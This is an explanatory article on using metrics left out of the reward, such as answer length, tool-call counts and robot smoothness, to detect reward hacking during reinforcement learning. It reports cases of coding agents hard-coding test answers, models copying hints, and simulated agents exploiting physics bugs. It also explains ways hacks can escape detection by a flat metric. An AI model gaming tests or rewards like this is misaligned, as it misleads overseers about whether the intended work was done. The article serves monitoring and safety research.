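# Side metrics left out of the reward as early warnings of reward hacking

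## What side metrics are and what they are meant to catch

A side metric is a property of an AI system's behaviour that engineers measure during reinforcement learning but deliberately leave out of the reward. Examples include the smoothness of a robot's movements and the length of a chatbot's answers. Engineers watch these metrics because a sudden change in one can be an early sign that the system has found a way to score well without doing the intended task.

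### The reward and what it misses

A *policy* is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that turns a situation or prompt into actions or text. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase a number called the *reward*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

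In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a math question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the update favours the two correct attempts. Anything else those two share, such as their length, also tends to become more likely. This is why quantities outside the reward change during training.

The reward usually stands in for the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want. *Reward hacking* is getting high reward through behaviour that does not serve that goal. Suppose a coding model earns reward for every visible test its program passes. If it is asked for a sorting function, it can write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers, which passes every test without sorting anything.

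Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that commercial coding agents sometimes hard-coded answers when they could access the test file. On 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, in 2.1%. On nine other problems, whose tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers, Codex hard-coded answers four times and Claude Code three times.

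Reward can rise in the same way during training whether a model is learning to program or learning the test answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those outcomes can differ by giving finished coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that checked each feature separately and hidden tests that combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The agents' visible scores were nearly perfect in almost every case, but their hidden scores varied widely, which nobody could have seen from the visible scores alone. Claude Code's hidden scores were roughly 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible ones. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap between visible and hidden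 scores as reward hacking, which seems too strong, since an agent that tried and failed to make its features work together would also show a gap.

The same split appears during training. In one run, Verma trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on separate questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Why engineers do not simply test the goal

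In both cases, a *held-out goal measure* exposed the problem. This is a direct test of the intended goal that training does not use, such as hidden tests or human grading, and it is the best check available where one exists. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) advises plotting true task metrics that do not enter the reward, because a training curve can rise while the real result gets worse. However, it is difficult to get such measurements often enough.

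Human grading is slow and noisy. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. Roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of software fixes, would not have been merged. The same reviewers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR corrected for their inconsistency.

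Experts grading for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, needed more than an hour to compare two pieces of work. Making one comparison for each of its 220 public tasks at each of 50 checkpoints would therefore take over 11,000 hours. An automated grader was much quicker and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't settle whether the grader can replace experts. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar automated judge and still concludes that human judges are necessary. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a building along with an attractive picture of the building made by an image generator.

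Hidden tests take less effort by comparison, but a policy can pass them without solving the problem. Gabor and colleagues withheld about 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten, and three times Claude Code found a shortcut that passed both the visible and the withheld cases without solving the problem in general. For some tasks, the goal can't be measured in time, such as when a model gives advice about a thirty-year investment and nobody can grade it before the next checkpoint.

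Side metrics monitor training between proper evaluations. A short program can count words or tool calls in every rollout using almost no compute, so an alarm may come well before the next round of grading. An alarm's *lead time* is the number of training steps between the alarm and visible damage to the intended goal.

### Side metrics and their neighbours

Verma imagines two search agents with identical accuracy. One runs a search, reads the results and answers from them. The other ignores the search tool and answers from memory, so it would fail on anything it had not memorized. Counting the searches per question immediately shows this difference, which measuring accuracy alone would miss.

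The search count differs from a held-out goal measure, such as the number of correct answers, where more is always better. An agent that runs four searches is not better or worse than one that runs two just because it searches more, so we should look for changes in the count instead.

A *monitor* is a classifier or language model that scores how suspicious behaviour is, so it has some notion of cheating built in. Gabor and colleagues ran a monitor and something close to a side metric on the same finished programs. The monitor was a language model that read the problem and the program and classified the attempt as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate solution. The other measure was a plain check for edits to the test files. The language model was the stronger detector, and GPT-5 in that role wrongly flagged only one legitimate solution among the clearly specified problems. But it needs a model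 call for every attempt, and its accuracy depends on its notion of a hack, whereas counting file edits doesn't require judging whether an attempt is a hack.

The same quantity can be a side metric in one run and a *reward component* in another. Verma first used search counts and grounding (how far the retrieved text supports the answer) as diagnostics, then added both to the reward, with points for grounding and a penalty for tool calls. Training then optimized them directly. In the resulting run, accuracy fell while grounding looked healthy at 88%.

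*KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, can also be a side metric in one run and not in another. Many teams plot it as a general gauge of change. But the standard recipe for training on human preferences, as described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), includes a KL penalty in the objective, so KL divergence is not a side metric in those runs.

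### From a moved metric to a suspicion

The reasoning behind a side metric is short. The metric was stable while the policy did the task as intended; it has moved; so the way the policy does the task may have changed. How much suspicion a move deserves depends on how often hacks move the metric compared with how often everything else does:

$$\frac{P(\text{hack}\mid\text{move})}{P(\text{no hack}\mid\text{move})}=\frac{P(\text{move}\mid\text{hack})}{P(\text{move}\mid\text{no hack})}\times\frac{P(\text{hack})}{P(\text{no hack})}$$

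Suppose 10 of 100 training runs end in a hack, and a side metric jumps in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the 90 clean runs. When the metric jumps, the chance of a hack is 8 in 26, or about 31%. That is about three times the original 10% and high enough to justify reading some rollouts, but most of the alarms are still false. When the metric doesn't jump, the chance falls to just under 3%.

The first weakness of side metrics is that harmless changes also move them. A policy that starts solving harder problems may well write longer answers. Engineers call any change in a policy's behaviour over training that nobody asked for *drift*, and side metrics register both harmful and harmless drift. In experiments by Gabor and colleagues, Google's Gemini deleted the testing script six times, which looks like cheating in a log of file edits. But its solution was correct every time, and the deletions probably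 came from a habit of tidying up that it learned in training.

Even a plainly bad change in a side metric does not show what caused it. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which students edit the reward for falling into pits that the agent should avoid in a small environment. At +20, ending the episode in the nearest pit is the highest-scoring policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. At +5, the agent also headed for the pit, even though another policy would have scored higher, because training had left it stuck on a convenient shortcut. The first agent needs a corrected reward and the second needs better training, but they look the same from the outside, and the exercise's designers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

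The second weak point is the 2 hacked runs in which no side metric jumped. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a lossy compression of what people want, in which a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. A side metric loses even more information about behaviour, since many different programs have the same length. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents a coding agent that shaped one branch of its logic around the settings used in a visible test. A patch like that could easily match a legitimate one in length and number of tool calls. If a policy hacks from the first step, its metrics may never move, because the engineers took their baseline from behaviour that was already wrong.

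### Guardrail metrics and Goodhart's law

People who run experiments on websites have long used a similar arrangement. They show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and judge the result by a headline measure called the overall evaluation criterion. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes the *guardrail metrics* that teams at Microsoft watch alongside it. These metrics do not clearly show whether a new feature succeeded, but the teams do not want to harm them much. Page load time is the usual example. Guardrails have since become standard practice, and are taught in the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020).

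Guardrail metrics also produce false alarms. When Microsoft tried opening links from the MSN.com homepage in a new browser tab, the homepage's average load time rose by 8.32%, although the page itself had not become slower. Visitors no longer needed the back button to return to the homepage, so the average no longer included fast reloads from the browser's memory. Experimenters have a control group, so they can usually establish that the new version caused the change, and they know that slower is worse. An engineer watching a training run often has only earlier values from the same run for comparison, and a metric for which neither a rise nor a fall is bad in itself.

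The idea also has roots in economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang and colleagues treat reward hacking as a case of this law. In their account, high reward goes with good work early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs where high reward no longer indicates good work. Side metrics are appealing because training does not optimize them.

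However, Goodhart's original observation also applies to that number. "The agent runs about two searches per question when it does the task as intended" is a statistical regularity, and engineers start using it for control when they discard a checkpoint or add a penalty because of it. Any process that favours policies which look good on a metric puts *optimization pressure* on that metric, even one as mild as keeping whichever of ten checkpoints has the most normal reading. After enough of this pressure, a steady reading may mean that the policy still does the task properly, or only that the surviving policies hack in ways the metric does not detect. The central question about side metrics is which ones stay informative under that pressure.

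## Why a quantity outside the reward moves during training

Training reinforces whatever the rewarded answers have in common, so a side metric such as average length can move along with the reward. In 1970 George Price published an equation describing how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. The same equation gives the change in a side metric at each training step and shows how the metric can stay constant while reward hacking becomes more common.

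### The Price equation for one training step

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive the equation for language models. Take a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$. Before the training step, this pair has probability $P(x,a)$, the chance of drawing that prompt and then getting that answer. After the step its probability is $P'(x,a)$. The ratio

$$w(x,a)=\frac{P'(x,a)}{P(x,a)}$$

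shows what the step did to the pair, so an answer with $w=1.1$ has become 10% more likely. Let $s(x,a)$ be the metric's score for the pair, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Let $s'(x,a)$ be the score after the step, in case the step changes that too, and write $\Delta s$ for $s'-s$.

If $E$ stands for an average taken with the old probabilities, the metric's average is $E[s]$ before the step. After the step it is $\sum P's'$, which equals $\sum P\,w\,s'$, or $E[ws']$. The change in the average is therefore

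$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta T &= E[ws']-E[s]\\
&= E[ws]-E[s]+E[w\,\Delta s]\\
&= \mathrm{Cov}(w,s)+E[w\,\Delta s]
\end{aligned}$$

The last line uses the definition of covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)=E[ws]-E[w]E[s]$, and $E[w]=1$. The ratio $w$ averages 1 because the new policy's probabilities add up to 1. This assumes that the new policy produces nothing that was impossible under the old one.

Biologists call the covariance the *selection* term. It is positive when high-scoring answers gained probability, negative when they lost it, and zero when score and change in probability had no linear relationship. The other term, *transmission*, covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for a metric that depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer. For example, a 400-token answer has 400 tokens whichever checkpoint produced it. Transmission can be nonzero if the score comes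 from the network's internal activity, or if the engineers replace the scoring model partway through the run.

The average also depends on the prompts. If a team switches to harder problems, $w$ includes the switch, and answers can get longer on average even though the policy would still answer each problem the same way. Soubki and colleagues avoid this by measuring on a fixed set of prompts held out of training.

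### The same hack with and without a signal

Suppose 80% of a coding model's answers are honest attempts, half of which pass the tests, and 20% are hard-coded answers, all of which pass. Honest answers average 400 tokens and hard-coded ones 150, so the overall average is 350. A training step multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1.2. The probabilities then sum to 1.12, so we divide each by 1.12 so that they sum to 1.

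| Kind of answer | Share before | $w$ | Share after | Tokens, if honest answers are all alike | Tokens, if honest successes run longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 40% | 1.071 | 42.9% | 400 | 450 |
| Honest, fails | 40% | 0.893 | 35.7% | 400 | 350 |
| Hard-coded, passes | 20% | 1.071 | 21.4% | 150 | 150 |
| Average before the step | | | | 350 | 350 |
| Average after the step | | | | 346.4 | 350 |

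If all honest answers are the same length, the average answer length falls from 350 to 346.4 tokens while hacking rises from 20% to 21.4%. The average falls because passing answers, which include the short hard-coded ones, average 317 tokens, while failing answers average 400.

A flat metric doesn't prove that a run is safe, because hacking can rise without moving it. Suppose now that honest answers average 450 tokens when they pass and 350 when they fail. This is plausible because a program that handles every case is often longer than one that misses some. Passing answers as a group then average 350 tokens, the same as failing answers. The covariance is zero, so the average stays at 350 although hacking rises just as fast as before. After ten such steps, hacking would reach about 30% with the average still at 350 tokens, whereas the average would have dropped to about 325 if passing and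 failing honest answers had the same average length.

The same update also changes the average answer length when the model is not hacking. An honest model that passes half the time, writing 380 tokens when it passes and 420 when it fails, averages 400 tokens. If the update raises its pass rate to about 55% and those two lengths stay the same, the average falls to about 398.

The share of short answers can rise even while average length stays flat. If hard-coded answers all stay close to 150 tokens and honest ones stay well above 200, the share of answers under 200 tokens rises from 20% to 30% over those ten steps. That share is also a side metric, with $s=1$ for a short answer and $s=0$ for any other, and it has its own covariance with $w$. So length may or may not reveal the hard-coding, depending on how engineers summarize it.

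The movement must also be large enough to stand out from sampling noise. The lengths in the example have a standard deviation of at least 100 tokens, so an average over 256 rollouts has a standard error of at least 6 tokens. A drop of 3.6 tokens would be hard to distinguish from noise, but a drop of 25 after ten steps should be visible. A rare hack is much harder to detect. If only 1% of answers were hard-coded at the start, one step would raise hacking to 1.09% and shorten the average answer by about 0.2 tokens.

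The example simplifies by making $w$ depend only on whether an answer passed. In a real run, $w$ reflects everything the update did. For instance, some training algorithms treat long and short answers differently, so length can change even when passing and failing answers are equally long.

### Hitchhiking in trained models

Soubki and colleagues call a property a *hitchhiker* if training changes how common it is even though the reward does not target it. They compare hitchhikers to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared in Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes. Belyaev, a geneticist, began breeding the foxes in 1959 and selected only for tameness.

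The first experiment used a policy small enough for exact calculation, which chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning reward, and either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how closely it was correlated with quality, then trained each version for 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common when it was associated with high quality and less common when it was associated with low quality. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not appear. The reward curve was the same in every version, so it did not show whether the trait was becoming more or less common.

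Adding up the covariances reproduced the trait's path exactly, as it had to, because the equation is true by definition for a fixed trait. The experiment therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it. A more serious problem is that engineers have to estimate the covariance from a limited number of answers, because nobody can list every possible output of a language model. In the small simulation, estimates from 64 or more samples per step came within about 0.005 of the true change in the trait's share, while smaller samples were off by up to 0.024.

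The next experiment tested the estimate on a small but real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In five conditions, each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B," and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

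The researchers showed the model each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option when the hint named it. A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model always copies it. Counting how often the model agreed with the hint would have been a poor metric, because a model that solves every problem also agrees with every correct hint.

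Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The effect of the hint ended near zero in the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions. In every condition, the accumulated covariance estimate, averaged over the three runs, finished within 0.033 of the directly measured change.

The threshold makes sense because random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. A hint with that accuracy is useless, but one that is right 50% of the time is worth copying for a model that struggles with the arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues present hitchhiking as different from reward hacking, but the distinction looks weak here. The model earned reward by copying the hint instead of doing the sum, which is close to the ordinary definition of a hack.

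The covariance has the same form whether a behaviour earns the reward itself or merely accompanies something that does, as the trait did in the small simulation. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to change the behaviour and leave everything else alone. To test answer length, for example, an engineer could pad a failing program with comments and run the tests again. If it still fails, the extra length earns nothing by itself.

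### Metrics taken from inside the model

The transmission term matters for measurements taken from a model's internal activity. Soubki and colleagues tracked features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate components. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school math problems for 20 updates and scored each answer on a feature by that feature's strongest activation anywhere in the answer. At the start, five of the 15 features they followed were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five were unrelated to correctness.

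They first trained only the layers after the one they were measuring. The same text therefore always produced the same activity at the measured layer, which kept transmission at zero. The covariance estimates then closely matched the measured changes, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where a slope of 1 means the estimates were the right size on average. Features associated with correct answers generally rose, and those associated with wrong answers generally fell.

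The movement levelled off around steps 3 to 5, but the model kept learning. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from about 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few. A metric can therefore level off early in a run while the policy is still changing substantially.

When the researchers trained all the layers, the average level of one feature fell over the first three updates in all three runs, although the feature was associated with correct answers at the start. This fall would mislead anyone watching the average, because training favoured answers that contained the feature, and that selection raised the average by about 0.10. But the network also came to represent the same text with less of the feature, which lowered the average by about 0.15.

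Those first figures were imprecise because some answers had such large values of $w$ that 512 samples carried about as much information as 6 to 12 ordinary ones. The researchers repeated the measurement with fresh answers and without $w$. They took three averages: the old network's scores for the old checkpoint's answers, the old network's scores for the new checkpoint's answers, and the new network's scores for those same new answers. The change from the first average to the second is selection, and the change from the second to the third is transmission. The signs were the same in all three runs, and the sizes were similar.

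The problem was also uneven across features. Transmission was on average 55% as large as the total change among the five features associated with correct answers, but only 2% among the five associated with wrong answers. An engineer who tracks an internal feature should run the three-average check periodically, because freezing half the network, as the first version of the experiment did, is rarely practical in a real run. Word counts and tool calls do not have this problem.

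### Accounting and forecasting

Calculating $w$ requires the policy after the update, so the Price equation explains a change that has already happened. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), Frank describes the equation as a notation for splitting change into parts, with no assumptions about what causes the change. The correlation of 0.98 in these experiments shows that the sampling worked, but not that anyone could have predicted the feature's path from the first checkpoint. Soubki and colleagues state that their method accounts for changes and doesn't forecast them.

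A forecast needs an assumption about how the update will choose $w$. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage* $A$, which is its reward minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The simplest assumption is that a small step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, so that $w\approx 1+kA$ for some small constant $k$. For a metric with no transmission term, the expected change within a group is then

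$$\Delta T\approx k\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,s)=k\,\rho\,\sigma_s$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and the reward within the group and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the metric. Engineers can calculate both from rollouts they already have, before the update happens. On this assumption, a metric moves fastest when answers to the same prompt vary a lot and the variation goes with reward.

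The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this kind for the reward itself. The reward's correlation with itself is 1, so the predicted gain depends only on how much rewards vary within a group. After fitting the constant on a single run, the Beam team predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. These predictions are useful but leave more than a third of the variation unexplained, and reward components are easier to predict than metrics outside the reward because training pushes on them directly.

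The team also looked at behaviours relevant to alignment. A behaviour's frequency just before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, though some behaviours changed dramatically during training. Predictions improved when the team combined the starting frequency with the behaviour's advantage under the reward, an idea they took from population genetics. They then used the predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary markdown and answers built from templates.

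Any such forecast goes out of date as training continues, because $\rho$ and $\sigma_s$ change. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, for example, the internal features' correlation with reward at the start predicted the general direction of their movement, but not its size or later path.

A single covariance also combines all the reasons a behaviour spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that measures the training pressures behind such a change. It is meant to help engineers find and change the part of training that makes a bad trait more common, instead of penalising the trait itself. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models.

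The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reasoning about what will earn reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning could start very rare and still dominate by the end if training was diverse enough. Intuitively, training reinforces a general habit on almost every task, but reinforces a task-specific trick only when that kind of task comes up. If this is right, adding new tasks to a run could shift a side metric on the old tasks even if their rewards stayed the same.

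### Drift in behaviour the reward ignores

In the coding example, honest passing answers and hard-coded answers always grew by the same factor, so honest passing answers stayed twice as common. Hard-coded answers could therefore never exceed one third of the total, however long training went on. In real policies, the ratio between two behaviours can change during training even when both earn identical rewards.

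Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, showed this with a toy model in July 2026. The policy has three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Each action $i$ has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_i$ with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $r_i$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward, training changes the scores at the rate

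$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The bracket is the same for both good actions, but the factor $\pi_i$ is larger for the more common one, because the policy tries that action more often and so reinforces it more. The logarithm of their probability ratio $\pi_1/\pi_2$ grows at the rate $(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-\bar r)$, which stays positive as long as action 1 is more common than action 2 and the worse action still has some probability.

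Suppose two good actions start with probabilities of 30% and 10% and each earn a reward of 1, while a bad action starts at 60% and earns 0. The average reward is 0.4. One update of size 1 raises the scores of the good actions by 0.18 and 0.06 and lowers the bad action's score by 0.24. The first good action rises to about 38% and the second to about 11%, so the ratio between them grows from 3 to 1 to roughly 3.4 to 1, even though both earn the same reward. If the first good action uses more words than the second, average length will drift towards that of the first.

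*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how models come to rely on a single strategy, derives a related result for language models. In that result, the change in an answer's probability is proportional to its current probability times a growth rate, plus noise. The growth rate depends on how likely other answers are and on how much training on them carries over to this one.

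Chance also affects where a side metric ends up. When Geodesic started the two good actions at equal probability and trained on small batches with large steps, some simulated runs ended up mostly with one action and some with the other, because an early lucky streak was enough to make one action dominate. Outcomes varied less with larger batches and smaller steps. Two runs with identical settings could therefore finish with different values of a side metric even if neither involved a hack, which is one source of false alarms.

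Geodesic also modelled a choice between doing a task faithfully and hacking it. The faithful approach succeeded 80% of the time, so it earned 0.8 on average, while the hack always earned 1. When the two started out equally likely, the policy learned to hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the faithful approach first, and its reward rose as intended. With more training, it turned sharply towards the hack, which was still the only way to earn more. There was no ceiling of one third here, because the policy chose between approaches and could not choose to be faithful only when that would succeed. A long stable stretch in such a run is little guide to what comes next, and an engineer who stopped checking after the reward levelled off would miss the change.

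In another version of the model, the policy had two internal motives, one aligned and one misaligned, that produced the same behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever motive was more common at the start came to dominate. Behaviour on the training tasks was identical in every run, so no side metric computed from it could have shown which motive dominated.

Geodesic warns that these toy models do not prove large language models behave the same way, and suggests a direct test. Researchers could first train models to show a harmless quirk, such as calling software bugs "goblins", in different proportions of their answers. They could then run reinforcement learning with a reward that ignores the quirk and measure how much of the quirk remains.

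## Choosing metrics for robots and simulated control

A simulated robot can exploit errors in the physics as well as gaps in the reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a team that evolved soft-bodied robots in simulation. Their simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and it took longer steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated across the floor.

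That team used an evolutionary search, but reinforcement learning can find the same kind of loophole because it also keeps whatever behavior raises the score. A robot using the exploit shakes quickly, hits the ground hard and travels further than its own effort can explain. Engineers can measure all three without including them in the reward.

### Physical metrics and the exploits they could reveal

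The first candidate is smoothness. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, a study of whole-body control for humanoid robots, measure it by the *action rate*:

$$R_a=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert a_{t+1}-a_t\rVert^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of commands that the policy sends at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. A higher value means bigger jumps from one command to the next.

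Another formula uses the frequency spectrum. A Fourier transform splits the commands into waves, where wave $i$ has frequency $f_i$ and amplitude $M_i$. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, then calculate

$$Sm=\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i f_i$$

where $n$ is the number of waves and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. Fast waves count for more than slow ones, so a higher $Sm$ means rougher control.

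Suppose a policy sends 50 commands per second to one joint. A slow sway with an amplitude of 1 that repeats every two seconds has an action rate of about 0.002. A tremor with a tenth of that amplitude that repeats ten times per second has an action rate of about 0.007. The tremor also contributes twice as much as the sway to $Sm$. Both formulas therefore detect vibration well but large, slow movements poorly.

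The frequency version can be the more sensitive of the two. In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), it picked up small high-frequency differences that the average change between commands did not show. Engineers should also apply these formulas to the body's movement, because in the soft robots the push came from the simulated ground, and a robot of that kind could shake even if its commands were smooth.

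*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, and *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) uses it to measure the smoothness of robot motion. Jerk should expose exploits that produce a sudden kick. In one anecdote, simulated creatures learned to knock two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a collision bug and threw them into the air. Jerk is harder to measure on real robots because calculating it from measured positions divides any position error by the time step cubed, which magnifies the error. At 50 measurements per second, a position error of 0.1 mm can add 12.5 m/s³ of false jerk.

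Energy per distance is the work done by the motors divided by the distance travelled. Engineers often also divide by the robot's weight so that they can compare robots of different sizes:

$$C=\frac{\sum_t\sum_j|\tau_{j,t}\,\omega_{j,t}|\,\Delta t}{m g d}$$

In this formula, $\tau_{j,t}$ is the torque at joint $j$, $\omega_{j,t}$ is how fast the joint turns, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, $mg$ is the robot's weight and $d$ is the distance. A suspiciously low value can be as much a warning sign as a high one. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed over the ground, some became tall and rigid and fell over, which covered distance with little or no motor work.

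An energy balance can reveal that a robot is exploiting a bug in the simulator. On fixed ground, a robot's kinetic and potential energy together cannot rise by more than the net work its motors do, plus any energy released from springs or similar parts. Sims's swimmers broke this rule by twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic pushed them through the water. The falling creatures obeyed it, since they only converted height into speed. Very low energy per distance is a less specific sign, because it can come from either a simulator bug or a loophole in the reward.

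Peak contact force and the depth to which a foot sinks into the floor are more useful metrics than average contact force. A robot that neither rises nor falls over time presses on level ground with an average force equal to its weight, whether or not it is hacking the reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, planted a hack in Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They altered the reward to add a bonus when the robot moved forward with high contact forces, imitating a sensor that malfunctions under hard impacts. A plot of peak force should show a policy learning to collect that bonus.

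Time near joint limits is the share of steps in which a joint is close to the end of its range, for example within 5%. It could expose a robot that rests against a simulated joint stop to hold itself up without using its motors. The same posture might damage a real joint.

None of these metrics catches every hack. Opryshko and colleagues also planted a hack in Reacher, a simulated arm, by giving it a one-time bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Staying still is smooth and takes little energy, so a count of long pauses would be a better metric for that hack.

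### Sudden shifts in larger models

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic test of how reward hacking grows with a policy's abilities. It used four simulated environments, in which the policy controlled some of the cars on a road, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid.

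The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards of three kinds. *Misweighting* gives the right terms the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. An *ontological* error replaces the goal with a different quantity, such as average speed in place of commute time. A *scope* error measures the right thing in too small an area, such as only the road near a junction.

For each reward, the researchers trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Five of the nine rewards led to policies that did worse on the intended goal. For four of those five, performance fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. The researchers call these sudden drops *phase transitions*.

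In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the policy controls a car on the ramp. The goal is to keep commutes short and avoid hard acceleration, but the reward uses average speed in place of commute time. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp, so the people in it never get to work. The average speed still goes up, because the cars on the highway no longer have to make room and they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp.

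Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25, and the average speed rises to 23.75 even though one car isn't moving.

Smoothness would be misleading here, because a stationary car has no jerk and uses almost no energy. An engineer who looked only for rougher driving would see an improvement. The share of time each car spends standing still would reveal the exploit immediately. Tracking time spent stationary would also have worked in Riverraid, where one version rewarded staying alive without shooting. Some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running.

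Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, measured a similar failure in simulated traffic. Their generative model learns from recorded driving, without reinforcement learning, and users can steer it towards a higher "speed" score. That score penalizes fast movement, so a car can raise it by stopping. An early version of the model scored six times as high as the final one, but 76% of its steered vehicles had stalled (moved less than 0.1 metres per step). The steered vehicles' average speed was 61% of that in the recordings, compared with 95% in the final version. This is good evidence that a count of stalled cars can explain a suspicious score, but it doesn't show that the count would have risen before the score became misleading.

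The experiments by Pan and colleagues have a similar limit. The sudden shifts appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so we can't infer from them how much warning an engineer would get within one training run. The experiments do show that a steady trend across small models is a poor predictor of a larger model's behavior.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could recognise the bad policies without data on their performance on the real goal. They gave it a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked and found acceptable. One of the researchers labelled the other policies acceptable or problematic according to their true performance and left out unclear cases.

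The detector runs the unknown policy and pauses at regular intervals. At each pause, it takes the probabilities $P$ that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions, and the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy would give in the same situation. It then measures how far apart they are, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)&=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\quad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)\\
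H(P,Q)&=\tfrac12\int\left(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\right)^2
\end{aligned}$$

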